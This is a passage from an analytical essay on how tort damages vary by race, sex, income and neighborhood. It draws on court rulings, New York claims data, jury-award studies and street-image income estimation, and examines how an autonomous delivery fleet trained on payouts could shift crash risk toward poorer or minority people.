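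Weinstein interrupted before the boy's expert could answer. "We have professors as well as gardeners who are Hispanics," he said, and told the jury that it could not treat the boy as an average Hispanic. Neither side objected. Weinstein said the jury could consider the boy's own circumstances, such as his mother's degree, the kind of family he came from and "where he is living".

The evidence that replaced the statistics on Hispanics was mostly about the boy's family. His rehabilitation expert, Kenneth Reagles, had looked at the schooling of 14 relatives, who were parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles. All had finished high school, about 60 percent had bachelor's degrees and 30 percent had master's degrees. When Weinstein asked how his opinion would change without the statistics on Hispanics, Reagles said it would not change materially. The landlord's economist, Bernard Lentz, had relied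 on those statistics more heavily. After the ruling, he estimated a loss of $1,384,776 if the boy would have stopped at high school and $2,509,542 if he would have earned a bachelor's degree. The jury's total verdict for the boy and his mother was $2,005,000.

Lentz's two estimates can be used to gauge how much the change of evidence mattered, although nobody did this calculation at trial. His report put the share of Hispanic men with at least a bachelor's degree at 13.1 percent. Weighting his estimates by that share gives an expected loss of about $1.53 million. Using the 60 percent figure from the boy's own relatives instead gives $2.06 million, so removing ethnicity raises the estimate for this child by roughly half a million dollars.

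Basing awards on family education would not have helped every Hispanic child. If only 5 percent of a boy's relatives had degrees, this method would give him $1.44 million, less than he would have received using the ethnic average. Weinstein quotes the legal scholar Laura Greenberg, who warned that judging poor minority children by their families' achievements reinforces past discrimination. He mentions two alternatives: starting from evidence that many children do well despite hardship, or treating each child as average until someone proves otherwise. He required neither, and his ruling left in place the link between a child's award and the parents' education. He also did not need to decide whether separate tables for men and women are constitutional.

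### A neighborhood average refused

In the Greyhound case, a Mississippi trial judge found the bus driver 10 percent at fault and awarded $1.1 million for each of the three children. The state's highest court upheld the finding of fault but threw out the awards. It saw no reason to tie the children's future to their mother's income, and questioned whether Greyhound would want to do so if she had earned six figures. It told the trial court to start from some kind of average income in the children's community.

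Neither the families nor Greyhound defended that instruction, and the supreme court reversed it. Mills wrote that a community average had no basis in Mississippi law and was just as speculative as the parents' earnings. He also objected that either method could give children from affluent places larger awards than children from poorer ones, which he called unfair and prejudicial. He argued that people move more than they used to and have more chances to study or train, so courts should not assume that they "forever remain shackled by the bounds of community or class".

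The court held that judges should presume a child without an earnings history would have earned the national average. Either side can challenge the presumption with evidence about matters such as the child's health, intellectual development, precocity or "relevant family circumstances". The court then restored the original awards. Sumone's estate received the same $1.1 million as her brothers' estates, although her own side's economist had put her lost earnings at little more than half of theirs. The opinion doesn't itemize the $1.1 million, but the outcome was uniform valuation, with the same damages for the same injury whichever child suffered it.

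The Mississippi rule goes further than Weinstein's rulings in one respect. Weinstein allowed the jury to consider where the boy lived, while the Mississippi court would not let the community's income set the starting point. If settlements for children followed the Mississippi rule, there would be less reason for a payout model to assign a higher value to a child on one street than to a child on another. But a defendant could still use the phrase "family circumstances" to bring the parents' income back in, and the presumption doesn't apply to adults with wages.

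### California's statute and the bills after it

A statute can do more than a ruling because most claims never reach a judge like Weinstein. California's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) added section 3361 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, damages for lost earnings or earning capacity in injury and death cases "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". The rule covers past and future losses and took effect in January 2020. The legislature cited a survey of forensic economists, who calculate these losses for courts, in which nearly half considered race and 92 percent considered gender.

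Section 3361 applies only to earnings. McMillan sued over pain, suffering and the cost of his care, so it would not have covered the race-based life expectancy at issue in his case. In its findings, the legislature condemned any general reduction of damages based only on tables and a person's protected class, but those findings are not part of the section. The section also doesn't specify which table to use instead. An economist could use the male average for everyone or an average of men and women, and the two give different sums. Income, schooling and address are not mentioned either. A woman whose employer underpaid her because of her sex may still recover only the wages she was earning, since the reduction comes from her payslip and not from a table.

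Legislators elsewhere have proposed broader rules. New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A05379* (2025) would create a "protecting rights in civil earnings determinations" act. According to the Women's Bar Association of the State of New York's *A.5379 / S.3888* (2025), a memo supporting the bill, it would also cover religion, sexual orientation, marital status and other characteristics, and would prohibit reductions based on statistical tables alone. LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, describes a stricter rule, under which damages could not be based on tables at all unless every party agreed. That rule might give family evidence more weight in a child's case, because national averages also come from tables.

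New Jersey's bill, *An Act concerning the calculations of certain damages in civil actions*, originally covered California's three categories. An amendment replaced them with every characteristic that the state's discrimination law protects. A bill in the U.S. Congress would have federal officials write guidance for the states on calculating future earnings without bias. It is unclear whether any of these bills had become law by October 2026, so California is the only state that can confidently be counted as having such a law. Sebok (2015), in *Can Tort Damages Discriminate?*, wrote that some states already required tables that combine races or sexes, without naming the states.

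### What still varies without race

Weinstein reproduced a Census Bureau table of estimated median earnings over 40 years for people who work full time all year. Readers can use it to compare the effects of race and schooling.

| Schooling | White men | Black men | Hispanic men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | $1.69m | $1.34m | $1.31m | $1.18m |
| Bachelor's degree | $2.85m | $2.11m | $2.08m | $2.03m |
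| Professional degree | $4.75m | $3.52m | $3.12m | $3.20m |

Among men with bachelor's degrees, Hispanic men earn 27 percent less than white men. Among white men, those who stopped at high school earn 41 percent less than those with a bachelor's degree. A court that ignores race but considers schooling therefore removes the smaller of these two gaps. In the 1986 federal work-life tables, the gaps by race and schooling were about the same size. Black workers had nearly seven fewer working years than white workers, and men with at least 15 years of schooling worked 6.5 years longer than men who had left high school early.

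Schooling also differs from street to street. Suppose everyone on two streets is a white man, and 60 percent of the men on one street have bachelor's degrees but only 20 percent on the other. The rest stopped at high school. Based on the table, lifetime earnings average about $2.38 million on the first street and $1.92 million on the second. A model trained on death claims from the two streets could learn that gap of about 19 percent, even though race plays no part in it. In a real city, where schooling and race overlap, such a model would bring back part of the racial difference in payouts.

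Jennifer Wriggins notes in her Jotwell review that discarding race-based tables does not remove the differences in victims' own wages. She praises Yuracko and Avraham's constitutional argument against the tables but says they offer no solution to this deeper problem, which they acknowledge.

### Should damages match the actual loss?

Corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer should repair the particular loss he caused, offers a serious defence of letting awards vary. Open Casebook's *Damages*, a teaching text, describes the core aim of tort law as making a deserving plaintiff whole, and gives the example of a car that mounts a sidewalk and injures both a wealthy diner and the low-paid waiter serving her. Say she earns $200,000 a year, he earns $30,000, and each misses a year of work. Paying both the average, $115,000, would leave her $85,000 short and him $85,000 ahead. The driver didn't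 cause the inequality between them, and it seems odd to correct it at the diner's expense. Unlike the economists' argument for letting care follow payouts, this one concerns what the driver owes these two people, whatever effect the award has on other drivers.

The defence is hard to answer for adults with steady jobs. It is much weaker for children, because nobody can observe what a three-year-old would have earned. An expert has to choose a group and assume the child would have resembled it. G.M.M. belonged to the group of Hispanic males, 13.1 percent of whom had a bachelor's degree, and to a family in which about 60 percent did. Both figures could be accurate, and a court can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Weinstein quotes an earlier article by Wriggins on how choosing a group involves value judgments about the right comparison and about how fast society will change.

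A racial average also lets a wrongdoer pay less because other people discriminated. If employers paid Black workers less in the past, a landlord who poisons a Black child today owes less. A defender of corrective justice can reply that the child would have faced some of that discrimination anyway, so the lower figure may still be the best forecast. Mallery sees a choice between statistical accuracy and equal damages for equal harm, and thinks a court applying the Constitution would have to prefer equal damages. Taken to its conclusion, though, his principle would also forbid awarding the diner more than the waiter, and neither Weinstein nor the California legislature forbade that.

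Dominioni compares the United States with England, France and Italy, and finds that the European courts use tables that combine all races. This makes it difficult to argue that tort law needs racial averages. Tables divided by sex play only a minor part in the three European countries, with England a partial exception. Dominioni infers that the incentive to shift risk onto women and disadvantaged minorities tends to be weaker in Europe. He bases this on how courts calculate damages, not on a comparison of who gets hurt.

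Dominioni adds that separate tables may distort more than the earnings calculation. People who see a number tend to make later estimates closer to it, even when it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A judge who has just read a low wage figure for a Black woman might award her less for pain, even though pain has nothing to do with wages. People also tend to see members of other groups as more alike than they are, and a table with one average per group may reinforce that. If he is right about anchoring, removing race from the tables would narrow the gap in payouts by more than the difference in lost earnings.

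## What settlement records and jury awards show about place

The delivery fleet in the two-neighborhood example drove faster in South because it expected to pay less for a death there. Lower earnings in poorer neighborhoods make that plausible, but expected liability also depends on how often victims claim successfully, and the example assumed that all of them do. If people in poorer neighborhoods claim more often, or if local juries award more, expected liability there could still be high. The American evidence on both points is patchy, and some of it goes against the fleet's expectation.

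### Claims in New York City

Settlements are usually private, but since 1957 New York City's courts have required lawyers who work for a contingent fee, meaning a share of whatever the client recovers, to file a "closing statement" when they finish a personal injury, property damage or wrongful death case. They must file even if the case settled before anyone sued, and even if the client got nothing. Each statement gives the client's address and the amount recovered.

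*Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (Helland and Klerman, 2024) uses the statements for 2003 to 2013 from the court division that supervises lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx. The courts released the statements only under strict confidentiality terms. Helland and Klerman counted the claims from each ZIP code and compared each count with the ZIP code's population and median household income.

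The average ZIP code had 3.55 claims a year per 1,000 residents. Each extra $10,000 of median income was associated with 0.335 fewer claims, a drop of more than 9 percent from the average. Harlem and the Bronx had many claims, and the Upper East Side had few. Helland and Klerman put the difference between the richest and poorest quarters of ZIP codes at about 40 percent, though by their own figures it is closer to 50 percent.

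The relation weakens as the sums get larger. The last two columns of the table below show the results applied to the average incomes of the poorest and richest quarters, $33,700 and $99,980.

| Claims per 1,000 residents a year | Average | Change per extra $10,000 of income | Poorest quarter | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 3.55 | −0.335 | 4.52 | 2.30 |
| Any recovery | 2.86 | −0.252 | 3.59 | 1.92 |
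| Over $20,000 | 1.27 | −0.073 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Over $50,000 | 0.67 | −0.018 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Over $100,000 | 0.38 | −0.008 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Helland and Klerman describe the effect of income as essentially zero for recoveries above $100,000. The bottom row still shows about 13 percent fewer of these recoveries in the richest quarter, but that difference is small compared with the gap for all claims.

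They attribute the pattern to how much a small claim is worth to the person making it. Someone with a high salary may not think a few thousand dollars is worth the hours with a lawyer. Even a few hundred dollars can matter to a poorer person, who usually also loses less pay by taking the time. People at any income have good reason to make a claim for a serious injury.

An average payout can also mislead. About 11 percent of successful claims from the poorest quarter bring in more than $100,000, compared with about 18 percent from the richest. The average payout per claim is therefore probably lower in the poor ZIP codes, even though their residents collect large sums at least as often. A model trained only on the amounts of past claims would predict lower costs in those ZIP codes, while one trained on the cost of every crash, counting crashes without a claim as zero, might predict higher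 costs there.

### From claims per resident to payouts per crash

Helland and Klerman wanted to know whether poor people can get legal help, so they measured claims per resident. A fleet would care about what it pays per crash. The two are connected by

*Claims per resident = injuries per resident × claims per injury*

and a poor ZIP code can have a high figure on the left because of either factor on the right. Take two invented ZIP codes with 10,000 residents each. In the first, 400 people suffer an injury in a year and 100 of them claim. In the second, 150 suffer an injury and 50 claim. The first has twice as many claims per resident. But only a quarter of its injured residents claim, against a third in the second, so a van that hits a resident of the first is less likely to face a claim.

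Helland and Klerman think injuries explain part of the difference, because poor people are more likely to live in unsafe neighborhoods, use older products and do dangerous work. To test this, they added each ZIP code's rate of traffic injuries to the calculation for 2012 and 2013. The effect of income shrank from 0.335 to 0.156, which they read as support for the explanation.

That support is weaker than it looks. ZIP codes with more traffic injuries had slightly fewer claims, but they would need to have more for the explanation to hold. The test also covered two years instead of eleven. Given how much injuries and incomes vary in the data, adding traffic injuries could account for at most about 0.03 of the 0.18 drop, so most of it must come from the change of years. When the researchers instead used accidental deaths over the full period, the effect of income barely changed. They consider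 both measures of injury poor.

One likely reason for the odd result is that the police log crashes by where they happened, while closing statements give the client's home. Midtown Manhattan has heavy traffic and relatively few residents. The mismatch is a bigger problem for predicting a fleet's behavior, because a van's software can identify the street the van is on but not where the person crossing it lives. On a street of offices, most pedestrians may live somewhere else. The closing statements also don't separate traffic accidents from falls and other injuries.

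The older Civil Litigation Research Project, published in 1980–81, came closer to measuring claims per injury because it began with people's grievances and followed what they did about them. *Do Black Injuries Matter?* (Cardi, Hans and Parks, 2020) reports that Black people in the project were less likely than white people to turn a grievance about an injury into a claim, though race did not predict who succeeded after claiming. In New York, ZIP codes with more Black and Hispanic residents had more claims per resident. Both findings could be right if those residents suffer more injuries, but two or three decades of change in how lawyers find clients could also explain the difference. Helland and Klerman mention that injury lawyers in New York often advertise on buses, and often in Spanish.

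New York may be unusual in other ways too. Earlier research on medical malpractice elsewhere generally found that poorer people claimed less, while the New York data suggest that they claim more. But the data are averages by ZIP code, so they would not show whether the better-off residents of poor ZIP codes make most of the claims.

### What county juries award

Few claims reach a jury, but when lawyers negotiate settlements, they consider what a local jury would do. They have long believed that juries in poor counties with many minority residents are generous to injured people. In New York this is called the "Bronx effect".

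In *Race, Poverty, and American Tort Awards*, Helland and Tabarrok (2003) used three sets of trial data and found that the average personal injury award tended to be 3 to 10 percent higher when a county's Black poverty rate was one percentage point higher. If the effect compounds, ten extra points of Black poverty would raise awards by about a third at the low end of that range and multiply them by about two and a half at the high end. For Hispanic poverty, the increase per point was as much as 7 percent, though that estimate was less certain. In two of the three data sets, awards fell as White poverty rose.

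These differences remained after the two economists allowed for other causes. The Independent Institute, a think tank, lists injuries, population density and type of case among those causes in its summary of their later book. It adds that settlements also rise with Black and Hispanic poverty. The institute's press release *Is The U.S. Justice System Broken and Can It Be Fixed?*, issued for the book, reports that the average award triples, from just over $400,000 to just over $1.3 million, as a county's overall poverty rate rises from 4.1 to 21.9 percent.

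A fleet that learned from these awards would have a reason to drive more carefully in a poor Black county than in a richer one, and less carefully in a poor white county. A search for racial targeting might miss the reduced care in poor white counties.

Other researchers have found weaker evidence that place affects outcomes. Helland and Klerman cite mixed evidence from federal courts by Theodore Eisenberg and Martin Wells, who found that awards tended to be lower where the Black share of the population was larger, although injured people in cities were more likely to win there. In state courts, injured people won more often in poorer areas and, less clearly, received higher awards. In *The Bronx “Bronx Jury”*, Vidmar and Rose (2001) criticised the existing evidence for the Bronx effect, but they also found that plaintiffs won product liability and malpractice cases more often in the Bronx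 than in richer counties nearby.

Kohler‐Hausmann (2011), in *Community Characteristics and Tort Law*, examined plaintiffs' chances of winning and their damages separately. Neither a county's racial make-up nor its incomes predicted whether the plaintiff would win, but expected damages were higher in counties with more poverty and income inequality. In one of her models, damages were also associated with the Hispanic share of the population, but Cardi and colleagues report that this association disappeared once she controlled for poverty and inequality.

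The studies disagree more about race than about poverty. None finds that awards are generally lower in poor counties, though white poverty in Helland and Tabarrok is the main exception. Lawyers' beliefs about a county can also affect settlements, even if those beliefs are wrong. If insurers pay more to keep cases away from Bronx juries, a model trained on settlements will predict higher payouts in the Bronx even if juries there are no different from juries elsewhere.

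A county is much larger than a street, though. If North and South are in the same county, their residents sue before the same jury pool, and a generous pool raises payouts in both. Differences in payouts between the two would then depend mainly on the victims. County awards matter more for vehicles that travel long routes, such as the trucks that Munich Re's score steers away from costly jurisdictions.

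### Lower awards for Black plaintiffs

The plaintiff's race may matter as well as the jury's. Cardi and colleagues review two studies of real verdicts. In one, Audrey Chin and Mark Peterson looked at trials from 1959 to 1979 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Black plaintiffs won less often than white plaintiffs and received about 74 percent as much for the same injuries. Black plaintiffs tended to sue Black defendants, and Chin and Peterson suspected that some awards were lower because those defendants had less money. A delivery company has more money, so the racial gap in awards against it could be smaller.

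Erik Girvan and Heather Marek studied verdicts from New York, Florida and Illinois between 2000 and 2010. The records didn't state race, so the researchers estimated it from surnames and census data. They found that Black plaintiffs received significantly less for pain and suffering, even when their economic damages were the same, but found no significant difference in awards for lost income or medical bills. Surnames are a rough guide to race, and the resulting errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

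In both studies, the cases may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Cardi and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment. They wrote scenarios based on well-known injury cases and changed only the race of the people involved. Participants in a national sample read one version of each, decided whether the defendant was responsible, and named a sum. They gave Black plaintiffs less than white plaintiffs for the same injuries. The participants were answering a survey, not sitting through a trial as a jury, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap in real verdicts to differences between cases.

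*The Color of Pain*, by the legal scholar Maytal Gilboa, suggests how the racial gap in pain-and-suffering awards arises. Jurors usually judge pain by the severity of the injury, and the paper cites research in which medical staff underestimated the injuries of Black patients. A juror may share that bias and then hear a doctor's testimony that reinforces it. Gilboa proposes tables of the average gap that courts could use to correct awards. California's ban on reducing damages by race would not help, since it covers only lost earnings.

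A county's juries can be generous overall and still award Black plaintiffs less than white ones. Suppose juries in County A award $1 million to a white plaintiff for some injury and $740,000 to a Black plaintiff, the ratio from Cook County. Juries in County B award everyone 50 percent more. If one plaintiff in five is Black in A and four in five are Black in B, the average award is $948,000 in A and $1,188,000 in B. A model given only the county will predict that an injury costs 25 percent more in B, which gives the fleet a reason to be more careful there. If the model can also estimate race from a camera image, it will predict that injuring a Black pedestrian costs 26 percent less than injuring a white one in either county, which would make the fleet less careful around Black pedestrians in both.

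The New York data also contain weak evidence of a gap between neighborhoods. Among ZIP codes with similar incomes, those with more Black residents had fewer recoveries above $100,000. Each additional percentage point of Black residents was associated with about 0.002 fewer such recoveries per 1,000 residents, so a 50-point difference would correspond to about 0.1 fewer, or roughly a quarter of the citywide average. In Manhattan and the Bronx alone, where the records are most complete, the estimate was the same size but much less certain. Helland and Klerman doubt that their data can separate race from income. They also warn that poor and minority plaintiffs may suffer more serious injuries and recover less for them, in which case the rates of large recoveries would understate the inequality.

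### Rideshare insurance in Chicago

*The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* (2026), from Gridwise, a commercial data firm that studies gig work, compares insurance costs across the Chicago metropolitan area. In Chicago's 20 lowest-income ZIP codes, insurance cost 37.6 percent more per trip than in the rest of the area, although the trips were about as long. Insurance made up 18.3 percent of what the customer paid in those ZIP codes, compared with 12.5 percent elsewhere.

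An operator that pays those costs would have a reason to send fewer cars to the poorest ZIP codes. But the figure doesn't show that injuring someone there costs more, because crashes may just be more frequent. Part of the gap could also come from city traffic, since the rest of the metropolitan area includes suburbs. And an average per trip doesn't separate payments to pedestrians from payments to passengers or other drivers, or show what any of them earned.

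Insurance costs also depend on the coverage the law requires. Ismail (2026) reports in *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* that insurance expense per ride in the West fell by 20.6 percent in a year. He attributes the fall to a California law that lowered the required coverage for crashes with uninsured and underinsured drivers. That coverage mostly pays people in the insured car when the other driver can't, so it has little to do with what a company owes a stranger it hits. The premiums insurers charge drivers by ZIP code are similarly hard to interpret.

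### When the poorer neighborhood costs more

The two-neighborhood example can show how much a difference in claiming would matter. Using location alone, the fleet predicted average payouts of $2.76 million in North and $2.04 million in South. Let *q* be the share of fatal crashes that lead to a successful claim in each place. South is the more expensive place to kill someone when

$$q_S \times 2.04 > q_N \times 2.76, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{q_S}{q_N} > 1.35$$

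So the incentive reverses once South's claim rate exceeds North's by more than about 35 percent. The next table keeps North's rate at 50 percent and uses the same link between speed and risk.

| Claim rate in South | Expected cost per fatal crash, North and South | Where the fleet takes more risk per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.38m and $1.02m | South, by 27% |
| 60% | $1.38m and $1.22m | South, by 10% |
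| 68% | $1.38m and $1.39m | About equal |
| 90% | $1.38m and $1.84m | North, by 26% |

With these payouts, the reversal is impossible if North's claim rate is above 74 percent, because no claim rate can exceed 100 percent. The rate for deaths may well be that high. The family has a large loss to recover, the police usually investigate, and a lawyer who works for a share of the payout will want the case. Far fewer people claim for a sprained wrist, so neighborhoods have much more room to differ. The New York figures fit this pattern, with a large gap between poor and rich ZIP codes in small claims and little gap in large ones. A planner could therefore have a reason to move minor collisions toward rich streets and fatal ones toward poor streets.

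Whether the New York gap is big enough to reverse the incentive depends on how often residents of rich and poor ZIP codes were injured, which Helland and Klerman could not measure well. The poorest quarter of ZIP codes had about 1.87 times as many successful claims per resident as the richest. If injury rates were equal, that would exceed the 1.35 needed to outweigh a payout gap like the one between North and South, but it would fall short if residents of the poorest quarter suffered at least 38 percent more injuries. For recoveries above $100,000, the ratio is only about 1.15, which is too low even with equal injury rates.

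A planner fitted to real payouts might therefore move risk in either direction, and the direction could differ between cities and kinds of injury. Removing race from its inputs would not determine the direction. To find it, a researcher would need a record of every crash, including those that led to no claim, with its location, the severity of the injury and who was at fault. They would then add up what the operator and its insurer paid in each place, including legal costs, and divide the total by the number of comparable crashes there. Calculating this average separately for deaths, serious injuries and minor injuries would show whether the incentive reverses for only some of them. The victims' earnings and home addresses would help explain any differences between places, though a planner could act on those differences without that information.

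A large operator that pays its own claims could do this from its files. An outside researcher would probably have to start in New York and link each person's closing statement to police and hospital records. The courts would have to allow this use of the statements, which is more intrusive than counting them by ZIP code.

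## Estimating income from the cars on a street

Payouts differ between streets partly because victims' earnings do, and the operator of a self-driving fleet doesn't need payslips to estimate those earnings. In 2017, researchers at Stanford showed that software could estimate the income, race and voting patterns of American neighborhoods from the cars visible in Google Street View. Self-driving vehicles carry cameras that could record the same cars.

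### Counting 22 million cars

In *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup* (2017), Gebru, Krause and colleagues chose cars because over 90 percent of American households own one and what people buy depends on their needs, tastes and money. They collected 50 million images of 200 US cities, mostly from 2013, with six camera angles at each point and 25 metres between points.

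They then took about 15,000 types of car from the website Edmunds and merged those that look the same from outside, which left 2,657 categories. They got labelled photographs of each category from sellers' adverts. Because adverts usually show one car in the middle of the frame and street scenes rarely do, 110 car experts also labelled about 70,000 cars in the Street View images.

One program found about 22 million cars in the images, or 8 percent of the cars in the country. A neural network then estimated each car's category. Gebru, Krause and colleagues report in *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (2017) that the network chose the exact category only a third of the time, but was right about the make 66 percent of the time, the price 62 percent, and whether the car was American or foreign 88 percent.

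The researchers also included the network's uncertainty in their counts. If the network gave a car a 60 percent chance of being a Honda and a 40 percent chance of being a Toyota, they added 0.6 to the area's count of Hondas and 0.4 to its count of Toyotas. Over thousands of cars, some of the errors cancel out.

For each city, ZIP code or voting precinct, they reduced the counts to 88 figures, such as the average price, the share of each make and the share of cars from each of five periods. They then used census data to fit a regression that estimates median household income as a weighted sum of these figures. They fitted it only on counties with names near the start of the alphabet and tested it on the others. They estimated race and voting in a similar way.

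The table shows how closely the estimates matched official figures. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the official figures, and a correlation of 0 would mean the two have no tendency to rise and fall together.

| Estimated from cars | Correlation by city | Correlation by smaller area |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income | 0.82 | 0.70 (ZIP codes) |
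| Vote in the 2008 presidential election | 0.73 | 0.57 (precincts) |
| Share of residents who are Asian | 0.87 | 0.77 (Seattle ZIP codes) |
| Share who are Black | 0.81 | 0.58 (Seattle ZIP codes) |
| Share who are white | 0.77 | 0.84 (Seattle ZIP codes) |

The estimates get worse as the areas get smaller, except for the white share in Seattle, which is only one city. Gebru and colleagues suggest that their demographic estimates are accurate for single precincts of about 1,000 people, but they report only voting results at that level.

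No single feature of the cars did nearly as well as all 88 together. Average car price correlated with a ZIP code's income at only 0.44, slightly below the 0.47 for the share of foreign cars. Some features also indicate race. Hondas and Toyotas most strongly indicated an Asian neighborhood, while Buicks and Oldsmobiles were associated with Black neighborhoods. A payout model that records the make of each car would therefore retain some information about race even after its engineers removed race from the data.

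### What has replaced counting cars

Later researchers stopped identifying individual car models. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Urban visual intelligence*, used software that labels every pixel in a street image as road, sky, tree, window, vehicle and so on. The categories' shares of the image were enough to explain 62 percent of the variation between neighborhoods in how many people had incomes below twice the poverty line.

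By 2026, much of the work on income used satellite images. Gong, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space*, predicted household income in six US metropolitan areas from compact numerical summaries of these images. Abbate, Gasparini and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning with satellite images enables high-resolution income estimation*, trained a neural network on much sharper images of Buenos Aires, in which each pixel covers half a metre. *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income* (2026) instead estimates income in São Paulo without images, using the shops and other places listed on Google Maps.

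These papers report R², the share of the between-area variation in income that the estimates explain. A correlation of 0.70 corresponds to an R² of about 0.49.

| Source | Input | Areas | R² for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues | Cars in street images | US ZIP codes | about 0.49 |
| Gong and colleagues | Satellite images | Small census areas in six US metropolitan areas | 0.44 |
| *Crowd-Sourced Geographies of Income* | Places on Google Maps | Small areas of São Paulo | 0.65 |
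| Abbate and colleagues | Very sharp satellite images | Census tracts in Buenos Aires | 0.88 |

The Buenos Aires figure is the best of these, but it probably overstates what a fleet could achieve elsewhere. Argentina's census doesn't record income, so Abbate and colleagues tested the network against incomes they had estimated for each tract from census and survey data. They warn that the network would need further training for places that look different. Gong and colleagues' results are a better guide for an American operator. When they fitted a separate model to each city, R² was 0.66 in Seattle and 0.47 in Chicago, and it tended to be lower in denser cities, where many delivery vans work.

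General-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text have done less well. *CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had 17 of them rate street images for features such as greenery, vehicles and building fronts, then used the ratings to predict facts about each area. The best R² was 0.24 for house prices and 0.31 for the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. A model designed for city images reached 0.56 and 0.42. The study did not test income itself, and newer general-purpose models may do better.

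An operator in the United States may not need pictures of a neighborhood, since it can look up the area's median income in census data. *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (Tan, 2026) compared image-based estimates from three small general-purpose models with a simpler method, which took the median of the five nearest areas. On a scale from 0 to 9.9, the models' house-price estimates were off by 2.1 to 3.0 points on average, and the simple method's by about 0.2. That gap is exaggerated because the data gave every tract in a ZIP code the same price. For population, the models' average error was 2.0 to 2.7 points, and the simple method's was 1.8. A camera is more likely to help a fleet by showing it the particular car ahead, since census tables don't describe individual cars.

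### From a neighborhood to one driver

Cars and income can be strongly correlated across neighborhoods even if a car is a poor guide to its own driver's income.

| Neighborhood | Value of each car | Income of each driver, in the same order | Average car and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 | $20,000, $80,000, $20,000 | $10,000 and $40,000 |
| Middle | $10,000, $15,000, $20,000 | $40,000, $100,000, $40,000 | $15,000 and $60,000 |
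| West | $15,000, $20,000, $25,000 | $60,000, $120,000, $60,000 | $20,000 and $80,000 |

The neighborhood averages for car value and income have a correlation of 1, but across the nine drivers the correlation is only 0.35. One driver in each neighborhood has a $15,000 car, and those three earn $20,000, $100,000 and $60,000. Someone who guessed the overall average income for every driver would typically be wrong by about $33,000. Using the car's value as well would reduce that error only to about $31,000.

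A bank deciding whether to lend to one of these drivers would learn very little from the car's value. A fleet operator can still use it, because the operator pays for many accidents and saves money if its predictions are right on average. The line that best fits the nine drivers predicts an income of $40,000 for the owner of the $5,000 car and $80,000 for the owner of the $25,000 car. If lost earnings make up much of the payout, the operator could save money by having its planner take more care around the second car. That would leave owners of cheaper cars at greater risk as a group, even though the predictions would often be wrong for individual drivers.

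The nine drivers are invented, and none of the studies of street images tested whether a car predicts its own driver's income. The closest result is from *Predicting Household Water Consumption Using Satellite and Street View Images* (2025), which reports 72 percent accuracy in sorting households in two Indian cities into income classes, using street images and data such as building size. Models that used survey answers instead reached 75 to 78 percent. But the researchers knew where each household lived, and a van's operators usually don't know where the driver of a passing car lives.

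A car can partly make up for this, since it indicates something about its owner's income wherever it goes. That matters most on streets where people from many neighborhoods mix. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery*, used satellite and street images to estimate how evenly different income groups visit 10,030 communities in 31 US cities. Their estimates correlated at 0.77 with a measure based on the movements of mobile devices. High fences and housing-only blocks were associated with less mixing, while commercial areas and wide multi-lane roads were associated with more. On a wide commercial road, the local median income is probably a poor guide to the incomes of passing drivers, so their cars may provide more additional information there.

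A car may be a poor guide to its driver's income. A well-paid engineer may keep a hatchback for 15 years, and a teenager may borrow a parent's new SUV. It is also hard to infer a driver's income from a rental car or company van, or a passenger's income from any car.

### Repair bills and lost wages

A vehicle's value affects the expected payout directly, because an expensive car usually costs more to repair or replace. The vehicle's value is also a proxy for the earnings of the people inside, which affect what they can claim if they are hurt.

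A car's value can be a poor guide to its driver's income. Suppose a shop assistant borrows a $90,000 SUV and a surgeon rents a $9,000 hatchback. If a van hits the SUV, the repair bill will be high, but the shop assistant's wage claim will be modest. If it hits the hatchback, the repair bill can't be much more than the car is worth, but the surgeon may claim a large sum in lost earnings. A model given only the vehicles will correctly predict higher repair costs for the SUV, but it will also wrongly predict higher wage claims.

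Removing attributes changes neither effect, because the model keeps the car's make and age and is still trained on both repair costs and wages. Uniform valuation would end the financial reason to use the car as a proxy for earnings, but the SUV would still cost more to repair.

Counting the direct cost of repairs is easier to defend, because it is a real loss whoever owns the car. Human drivers already leave extra room beside a parked Ferrari, and it's hard to object if software does the same in a car park, where a collision is unlikely to hurt anyone. But on a fast road, extra distance left to protect an expensive car also protects the people inside it. Other people then get less protection because their cars are cheap, even if the planner doesn't estimate their incomes.

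Repairs matter most in minor collisions, where they may be the whole payout. New York's small claims suggest an incentive to move minor collisions to rich streets, but the cost of repairing the expensive cars there weakens it.

### Older cars and worse injuries

An old car tends to indicate lower pay, but it may also protect its occupants less, since newer cars generally have more airbags, stronger cabins and better stability control. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reported in 2018 that among people in cars involved in fatal crashes, 26 percent died in cars from model years 2013 to 2017, compared with 55 percent in cars from 1984 or earlier. These figures are consistent with decades of improvement in crash protection, but they exclude crashes in which nobody died and don't account for possible differences in occupants' age or seat-belt use.

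People in an old car are more likely to suffer a serious injury, so a planner trained to reduce injuries would have a reason to take more care around one. A planner trained on payouts would have the same reason, but also an opposing one, because those people may receive less for their injuries. In this invented example, a serious injury costs the operator $600,000 if the victim is in a new car and $450,000 if the victim is in an old one, because the lost earnings are lower.

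| Per crash | New, expensive car | Old, cheap car |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious injury | 2% | 3% |
| Payout for that injury | $600,000 | $450,000 |
| Expected injury payout | $12,000 | $13,500 |
| Repairs | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Total expected payout | $22,000 | $16,500 |

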